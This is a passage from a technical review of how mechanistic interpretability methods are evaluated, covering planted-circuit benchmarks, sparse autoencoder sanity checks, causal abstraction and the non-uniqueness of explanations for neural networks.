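- Edgewise subnetwork probing does the same for connections.

Each method's score is the area under its ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

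ACDC did best overall, although its lead over EAP-IG could easily have been chance. A randomly chosen score from ACDC's 16 is higher than a randomly chosen score from plain EAP's about 91% of the time. The figure is 74% against subnetwork probing and only 54% against the edgewise version. But on a network that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

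Plain EAP's poor result may be partly due to the benchmark. The networks were trained until they made no errors, which made the derivatives that EAP relies on very small. ACDC had more trouble finding circuits in these networks than in the compiled ones, so testing it only on compiled networks would have made it look better than it is.

Before InterpBench, researchers mostly compared these methods on circuits that people had found by hand in real language models. Those comparisons hadn't clearly shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. One of the circuits, in GPT-2 small, helps the model identify who receives something, such as Mary in a sentence where Mary and John go shopping and John then gives away an apple. Gupta and colleagues checked the published circuit and found that some components outside it affected the answer more than some inside it. Patching the first MLP layer,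 which the circuit's discoverers hadn't studied, changed the answer in 99.9% of cases. A method would still have been penalised for including this layer, because it wasn't in the published circuit.

More test networks would help, but RASP programs are hard to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 of them with their compiled transformers. Language models wrote some of the programs, and people wrote the ones the models couldn't. Most use between three and ten RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, wrote correct RASP programs for 57 of 101 test tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and correct Python programs for 96% of the same tasks. The paper doesn't score any interpretability tools on the transformers. Gupta and colleagues have since used the TracrBench programs to train 59 networks that are more natural than the compiled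 ones.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a broader test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with separate contests for finding circuits and finding variables. It uses four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tasks that include the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models. The benchmark therefore measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a contrasting input:

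f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the logit of the right answer and the logit of the answer to the contrasting input, and "nothing" means replacing every component. A circuit that reproduces the model's preference exactly has f = 1. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes and report the average distance from 1, so a lower score is better.

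They also trained one extra model with a planted circuit, following the InterpBench approach, so they could score methods by AUROC. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of a competition in November 2025 that covered both kinds of model. The table uses its scores for several versions of EAP, on the planted circuit and on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. The versions differ in which values replace the activations they remove, or in how they calculate derivatives.

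| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, optimised constants | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP, contrasting input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All five methods beat random choice by a wide margin on the planted circuit, but even the best would rank an irrelevant connection above a real one about 19% of the time. The order of the methods also differs between the two columns. EAP with average activations was second best on the planted circuit, yet its circuits reproduced GPT-2's behaviour far less well than those of the method that came last on the planted circuit.

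This comparison is limited evidence because the columns describe different networks and there is only one planted circuit. The GPT-2 score is also computed by replacing activations with those from a contrasting input, so it may favour methods that do the same. But the comparison suggests that the method whose circuits best reproduce a model's behaviour may not be the best at finding the real connections.

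The competition entrants improved mainly on the behavioural measures. One team combined the scores of several methods. Another discarded connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others, and reached a distance of 0.01 on the Mary-and-John task in two models. The same approach scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues report no score on the planted circuit for any of the entrants' methods.

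### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether behavioural scores can identify a good circuit, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models. For each known or published circuit, they made rivals of the same size by swapping some of its components for others. They didn't use a search method, so any mistake came from the scoring.

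Each circuit's score measured how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's when everything outside the circuit was replaced. A separate test on new prompts measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network. The score counted as wrong if the better-scoring of two circuits agreed with the network less often.

How often the score chose the worse circuit depended on what they put in place of the missing activations. When they used activations from other prompts, it did so in at most 9.3% of comparisons between a planted circuit and a rival. These mistakes hardly mattered, because the circuits it chose agreed with the network, on average, less than half a percentage point less often than the ones it rejected. When they used zeros, the score was wrong in up to 77% of comparisons. In a network that swaps neighbouring items in a list, it was wrong 72% of the time,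 and the circuits it wrongly chose agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often on average.

Replacing activations changes the inputs to the parts of the circuit that remain, so the score partly measures how well a circuit works on unusual inputs. Geng and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 persistent mistakes by restoring some of the network's original signals. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them. Jonas and Kording's lesions resemble replacing activations with zeros, because they also fixed a part at one value whatever the rest of the system was doing.

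Similar mistakes occur with real search methods. In the four language-model tasks, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by the same method. Even with activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Their test counts a circuit as better if the circuit gives the network's answers more often, but a circuit could do that without containing the planted connections.

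### Planted features

Sparse autoencoders need a different test, because the networks in InterpBench perform only one task each and have too few features to show superposition. Researchers instead generate synthetic activations from features they have chosen, and check whether the autoencoder recovers those features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once. For each true direction, they then found the most similar direction the autoencoder had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

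When all the features were equally common, three of the four types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only three of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK allows the same number of active features for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across inputs. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features.

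Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as they are in practice. The most common could appear in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four types of autoencoder now accounted for 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features, and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. If real models are similar, an autoencoder could describe most of a model's activity while missing most of its features.

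*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing autoencoders with only 4,096 features, because autoencoders for real language models are also thought to have fewer features than the models do. An autoencoder of this size can't learn all 16,384, so the test measures whether the features it does learn are real.

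None of the types of autoencoder they tried was perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must reconstruct the activations several times using increasingly large sets of features, learned the most accurate features despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active features one at a time, improved their reconstructions without learning the true features. Researchers had seen a similar pattern in autoencoders trained on real language models. In both studies, good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had found the features.

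These tests are built on the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that features are directions that add together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails when this assumption is true by design is unlikely to work on a real model. But success on these tests wouldn't show that real models represent features this way.

### Random autoencoders and untrained networks

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that only synthetic models allow a direct check of whether these scores reflect an autoencoder's quality. On real models, researchers can at least check whether the scores fall when there is little or nothing to find.

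Korznikov and colleagues did this by training autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B with either the feature directions or the patterns that activate them fixed at random values. In a milder version, each direction could change as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when the researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 when they used features to edit facts in the model.

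The results are less damning than they look. For reconstruction and editing facts, only autoencoders with the mild handicap came close to ordinary ones. Those with completely fixed directions accounted for 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for ordinary autoencoders. The mild handicap also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The concept-detection result is more worrying, since completely fixed directions did about as well as learned ones. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Jonas and Kording had the same problem on a smaller scale when they compared six patterns with 25 known signals.

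In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead removed what the models had learned. They took language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on both the randomized models and the originals. A language model then described a sample of the features and tried to identify from each description where the feature was active.

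The scrambled and trained versions of the largest model had very similar scores. The gap was wider for small models. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each token with fresh random noise, so that a repeated word no longer gave the model the same input. The scores for scrambled models therefore seem to come from regularities in the text. A random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, and an autoencoder can find that pattern.

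Jonas and Kording's transistors were misleading for a similar reason. Some responded strongly to the brightness of a pixel, although none of the five in their paper helps to set it. In both studies the measured relationships are real, since a transistor does switch more when the screen is bright, and a feature in a scrambled model does become active on a particular word. But these relationships don't show that the chip uses the transistor to set brightness, or that the model learned the feature to predict text. The scrambled models are the clearer example, because they can't predict text at all.

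The features themselves do differ. Heap and colleagues found that features from scrambled models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared features from a scrambled and an ordinary version of the 70-million-parameter model and found little similarity, less than between autoencoders trained separately on the ordinary model. This comparison is only a partial answer, because Heap and colleagues' scores could also distinguish the two versions fairly well at that size.

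Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies with better results for autoencoders. In one, features from a trained chess-playing transformer captured the game much better than features from a random one. In another, description scores clearly distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely compare against random networks and measure how abstract features are. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing a model has learned.

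### A transcoder with the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can be wrong in a further way, because it replaces a layer's computation as well as describing its activations. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, in an informal note from Anthropic. The layer takes a list of numbers and removes their minus signs. For each number x it computes

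|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A perfect transcoder would have two features for each position in the list, one for positive values and one for negative values. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these.

Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that became active on p and produced the whole answer at once, and its ordinary features for the first three positions stopped activating on p. The transcoder had memorised p, although the layer itself processes p like any other list.

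Training penalises a transcoder for active features. The correct mechanism needs three active features to handle p, while the memorised one needs only one, so memorising p lowers the penalty without making the answer worse. Olah found that memorisation required both the repetition and the penalty.

The difference shows up when one of the inputs changes. Suppose the extra feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds its value to each of the first three outputs. On p it gives 1, 1 and 1, which is correct. If x₂ falls to 0.5, the layer gives 1, 0.5 and 1, but this feature alone gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The transcoder's first output depends on the second input, so a researcher who traced its connections would report an influence that doesn't exist in the layer.

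Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The layer's Jacobian has non-zero entries only where an output meets its own input. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the full tables would take a lot of computation for a large model, so Olah estimated the difference by multiplying both by random vectors. With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the first three positions were still slightly wrong.

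It isn't clear how well this would work on a language model. A transcoder might match the layer's Jacobian artificially, by adding features that have large weights but are barely active, with little penalty. Olah also expects superposition to add small, meaningless entries to a real layer's Jacobian, so an exact match might be undesirable. Replacing one layer at a time already gives some protection against finding a different algorithm, because the transcoder has to match the real activations after each layer. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. But the toy transcoder went wrong within a single layer, where this protection doesn't apply.

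### Location, variables and the whole algorithm

The circuit-finding methods identify where in a network a computation happens. On the network that counts x's, a perfect result would pick out the first MLP layer, the second attention layer and the connections between them. It wouldn't show that the MLP layer marks the x's and the attention layer takes an average. A method can get a perfect AUROC by finding the location alone, and even on that easier task the best score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's planted circuit is 0.81.

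In the benchmark's second contest, a researcher names a variable, such as the country a city is in, and the tool has to find which part of the model's activations holds it. The researcher then changes that part and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should if that part holds the variable. Mueller and colleagues got the best results from distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to learn which directions to change. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's individual neurons.

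In the 2025 competition, one team improved on these results, partly by using non-linear methods to translate activations into variables. A more flexible translation can make a match easier to find, so a higher score is harder to interpret. Distributed alignment search also works only if someone has already proposed the right variable. Sparse autoencoders can be used without a proposed variable, but in the tests with planted features, most types found fewer than one in ten of those features when some were rare.

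These benchmarks don't test whether a tool can write down the program that a network runs. Thurnherr and Scheurer mention two projects that come closer, which trained other networks to produce a compiled transformer's RASP program from its weights. Those projects trained on random combinations of a few operations, which seldom resemble realistic algorithms, and compiled weights are far tidier than trained ones. The best examples of complete algorithms recovered from trained networks, such as the rotation method for addition modulo 113, came from people who studied one small network in great detail. Nobody had built those algorithms into the networks, so the researchers had to judge their answers by how well they predicted the effects of changing the network.

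## Whether there is one algorithm to find

The researchers who worked out how a small network adds modulo 113 tested their account by changing the network and checking whether it responded as they had predicted. This kind of test can expose a wrong account, but if two incompatible accounts both pass, it can't show which is right.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions behind the analysis could determine its value. If you can measure only the sum of two numbers, you can't identify either number, however precise the measurement. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, and calls an explanation of a network identifiable if exactly one explanation meets the accepted standards. Identifiability in this sense concerns a single network with fixed weights, which is a separate matter from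 different networks learning different algorithms for the same task, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

### Swapping a value between two runs

One of the strictest standards in use is causal abstraction, which requires matching changes inside the algorithm and the network to have matching effects:

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm.

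Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs match or both pairs differ. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons haven't managed it. If A₁ to A₄ are the four objects, a natural algorithm has three steps:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same, and 0 otherwise
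- B₂ = 1 if A₃ and A₄ are the same, and 0 otherwise
- The answer is yes if B₁ = B₂, and no otherwise

They also give a network, built by hand, that follows this algorithm. A simplified version is enough if each object is just a 0 or a 1:

- u₁ = ReLU(A₁ − A₂) and u₂ = ReLU(A₂ − A₁)
- u₃ = ReLU(A₃ − A₄) and u₄ = ReLU(A₄ − A₃)
- y = |(u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄)|, and the answer is yes if y = 0

Suppose a researcher thinks that u₁ and u₂ together hold B₁, which is 1 when they are equal. To test this, the researcher uses activation patching to copy a value from one run (the source) into another (the base). Let the base be 1, 1, 0, 0 and the source 1, 0, 0, 0:

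1. On the base alone, the algorithm and the network both answer yes.
2. On the source, the algorithm has B₁ = 0. Copying this into the base run leaves B₂ at 1, so the answer becomes no.
3. On the source, the network has u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. Copying these into the base run gives y = 1, so the answer again becomes no.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the two answers agree. With n possible inputs, it is

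IIA = (1/n²) × the sum over every base b and source s of [A(b, s) = N(b, s)].

A(b, s) and N(b, s) are the answers that the algorithm and the network give after the swap, and the bracket counts as 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The example has 16 inputs and 256 pairs, and the answers agree for every pair, so the IIA is 1. If the researcher had matched B₁ with u₁ alone, the answers would have agreed for only 168 pairs, an IIA of 0.66. With 0, 1, 0, 0 as the source, for instance, u₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it doesn't change the network's answer, but the algorithm's answer changes to no.

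Trained networks seldom keep a variable in particular units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that describes a layer's activations h in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back:

new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h from the base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h from the source))

Distributed alignment search learns φ from examples, and researchers normally restrict it to rotations. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on the task with two pairs. They couldn't match the three-step algorithm to sets of the network's units, but they could match it after rotating the activations of a layer.

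### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for a computer to try every circuit, and found that a great many explanations passed their tests. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The researchers tested both usual approaches, starting from the circuit and starting from the algorithm.

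Starting from the circuit, they tested every sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways to label its units as logic gates that fit the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidates and searched for units that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

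For another XOR network of the same design, they considered 56 logical formulas that are equivalent to XOR. Four of them had valid mappings in the network, including these two:

- Formula 1: NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)
- Formula 2: NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

| A | B | Formula 1: not both | Formula 1: at least one | Formula 2: both | Formula 2: neither | Output of either formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
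| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Formula 1 checks two conditions and outputs 1 if both hold. Formula 2 checks for two ways to fail and outputs 1 if neither occurs. These competing accounts differ only slightly, since each intermediate value in one is the opposite of a value in the other. Many people would call them the same algorithm, so the counts probably overstate the disagreement.

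The labellings of circuits include a more serious conflict, even though the researchers had excluded plain reversals of 0 and 1. In one circuit, the same unit could mean either "not both" or "neither", depending on the activation threshold that separates 0 from 1. With the threshold at −0.003, the unit is 1 unless both inputs are 1; at 0.321, it is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Its activation must therefore have at least three levels, which fall as the number of 1s in the input rises. It might be more natural to say that the unit counts the 1s, but the search allowed only two-valued labels, so some of the ambiguity may come from that restriction rather than from the network.

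As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from the circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from the algorithm. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The true numbers of explanations are higher, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

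Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three units in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the researchers went from one logic gate to four, then didn't change significantly as they added more. They had expected a network trained on more tasks would use its units more efficiently. A large language model has many more units than these networks but also performs many more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

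They also trained a larger network, with layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Listing all its circuits was infeasible, so they searched only the last four layers, using the activations that real images produced there. They found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The result suggests that realistic data don't remove the ambiguity. It is weaker evidence about the effect of network size, because the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks.

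*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a search for alternative explanations in language models from three families. The researchers tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that are usually reported as explanations. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

### When the translation does the work

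A flexible alignment map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the two-pair task that computes whether the first pair matches (D₁) but doesn't use the result. It computes the final answer (D₂) directly from all four objects, without separately checking whether the second pair matches.

Now let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. B₁ and B₂ always have the values that the three-step algorithm requires. Changing B₁ but not B₂ means changing both D₁ and D₂, and the circuit's output then changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. The circuit passes the test only because the translation makes a comparison that the circuit never makes. Geiger and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to say that the circuit implements the algorithm.

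Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the same thing can happen with almost any network. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally test. It has five assumptions:

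1. It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of all texts.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real networks, though they acknowledge exceptions to the second and third. The second assumption means that the input can be determined from the activations. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input, compute any variable of any algorithm from it, and store the result in one of the new coordinates. The third assumption means that some activations will always lead to the answer the algorithm requires after a swap, and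 the map can convert the swapped coordinates into those activations.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn one. They used the task of naming who receives something, as in the sentences about Mary and John. The algorithm first determines which of two orders the names come in. With a flexible neural network as the map, they got an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models whose weights were still random. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gets the answers right.

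Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, they will always find a match. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled choice between these extremes, and they point out that an earlier debate about probing classifiers never resolved the same problem. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence in a clearly non-linear way. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, so the risk of missing variables in those models was still mostly hypothetical.

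Philosophers had a similar argument about minds. In early theories, a physical system performs a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's states, step by step. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this is far too easy to satisfy. Searle claimed that by this standard the wall behind him was running a word processor. The usual response was to limit which mappings count. Geiger and colleagues make that limit explicit by defining implementation only relative to a suitable class of mappings.

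The experiments on untrained models were also somewhat encouraging for interpretability, because the simplest map that worked did reflect what the model had learned. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to get the sentences right after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training, so its score didn't show what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear maps, but they say they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute something that the model doesn't do.

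### Restricting the maps

Allowing only rotations, or at least only linear maps, rules out the serial-number trick but not a subtler one. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output.

Their main example is a model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular. Suppose one of its activations, g, is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the model never uses it. Another, n, is −1 for any singular subject, and the model chooses "are" if n is positive. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to show how the trick works. Instead of g and n, a researcher could use their sum s = g + n and their difference d = n − g, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees and rescaling them. The researcher then copies s from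 a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man:

| | g | n | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| Source: "woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Base after copying s | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Now n is positive, so the model chooses "are". Copying s in the other direction sets n to −4, and the model still chooses "is". Someone who saw only the swaps might conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women, although it never connects gender with number.

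Sutter and colleagues found a map of this kind for a real model, Pythia-1b. Nobody would propose that rule about verbs, so the result is harmless in itself. They then found a more troubling case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. A researcher might well think that it carries a one from the units to the tens, as people do on paper. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

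Rotations had failed to find such a variable in this model. The researchers then let the map apply any reversible linear function to two of the rotated coordinates, and the swaps worked well. But one of the two directions only separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. When they removed both from the model's activations, its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the pair to carry, because models can compensate for a missing part.

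Restricting the maps still helps, since a search using only rotations didn't find the false carry. But the researchers proved that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions. They also suggest a way to recognise it. For the genuine rule that a verb agrees with its subject, singular sentences already lay in the part of the space where changing the activations produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the part for plural verbs. In the two false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

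### Accounting for every part and trying new inputs

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network. Causal abstraction in its full form covers all the network's states, but researchers who calculate IIA usually check only the parts they have matched to a variable. Under the stricter rule, they would also have to show that the parts they left out make no difference. Removing the two directions from Llama was a related check, which showed that a supposedly essential part made almost no difference. Many of the 85 XOR circuits might fail the stricter rule, because each only had to work with the rest of the network removed.

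Preferring the simplest explanation is a weaker remedy. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. A researcher could also keep only the circuits that survive small changes to the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing those examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes guarantees of stability. Such a guarantee would rule out circuits that depend on accidents of sampling, but a method could still find the same wrong circuit every time.

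Testing on new inputs works well against the most flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its IIA was low. A map that has in effect memorised individual inputs has no basis for handling unfamiliar ones. But the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs. The map that scored 100% on untrained models had also passed a test on sentences it hadn't seen, and so had the linear maps that found the false carry.

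Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. They discuss a network that follows the three-step algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as the same. Strictly speaking, the network implements a slightly different algorithm that includes this exception. The simple algorithm fits the data less closely but may still be the better explanation, because it lets a researcher describe the exception as a mistake and may lead to better predictions elsewhere.

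### Accepting several explanations

Some researchers don't mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. An interpretability researcher could similarly accept any explanation that correctly predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it.

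This is a good answer as long as the explanations agree about whatever the researcher wants to know, as they always do in mechanics. But two explanations of a network may agree on every swap anyone has tried and still disagree about an untested input or a damaged unit. A researcher who wants to turn one behaviour up or down can check the result directly, but one who wants assurance about untested situations has to know whether the rival explanations agree there too.

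Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the idea that all the surviving explanations are equally good. They hold that a network has a single "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that a theory's successful predictions would be a miracle if the theory weren't roughly true. They argue that a network that handles new data well has probably captured something real, and that an explanation that correctly predicts the activations in every layer has probably captured what the network does.

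The argument gives a reason to trust a very successful explanation, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can succeed. If thousands of incompatible explanations of an XOR network pass equally well, passing is no reason to believe any one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is harder to meet because it requires an explanation to match the activations closely. Neither "not both" nor "neither" does this for a unit with three levels. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition does much better, because its formulas predict the activations of most units.

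However, if explanations must match the network ever more closely, eventually the only one that qualifies is a complete list of the network's weights and activations. There is only one such list, and nobody disputes it. Rival explanations appear when people simplify, because they can leave out different details.

### When two explanations are the same

Counting explanations makes sense only if researchers can tell when two of them are really one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate this from a sample:

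1. Take two networks and make variants of each by altering only parts that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Measure how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variants than to the other network.

If a network is no closer to its own variants than to another network, the two networks probably share an interpretation. This comparison gives a score called congruity, which is 1 when the comparison doesn't distinguish the networks and 0 when it always does. A researcher can calculate congruity without knowing either network's algorithm.

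Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The scores therefore reflected how similar two algorithms were as well as whether they were the same, which suits cases like the two XOR formulas.

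The next test used the sentences about who receives something on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, someone could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

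However, the method depends on some of the same disputed choices. To make the variants, a researcher must already know which parts of a network don't matter. Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits for this in the language models. Linear comparison could also miss a similarity between networks that encode the same variable in different non-linear ways.

Two other papers reach different conclusions about whether competing circuits are equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varies the inputs but keeps the task the same in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and finds circuits that have different parts but are functionally interchangeable. If this is typical, much of the apparent disagreement between circuits is harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds circuits that are not interchangeable. The results are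 compatible because one paper changes the inputs and the other changes the method. A researcher who publishes a single circuit should therefore check whether a different reasonable method would have given one that behaves differently.

### Uniqueness and reconstruction

This problem is worse for people who want to reconstruct a system's behaviour. All 56 of the XOR formulas reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, so comparing outputs can't eliminate any of them. Looking inside the network, with the tests that Méloux and colleagues criticise, eliminated all but four.

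Someone who wants only a working replacement for XOR may not care which formula they have, because the formulas agree on all four possible inputs. Requiring a simple model rules out lookup tables but often leaves several candidates. The choice between them matters once someone asks about a fault, as it did for the textbook and NAND adders.

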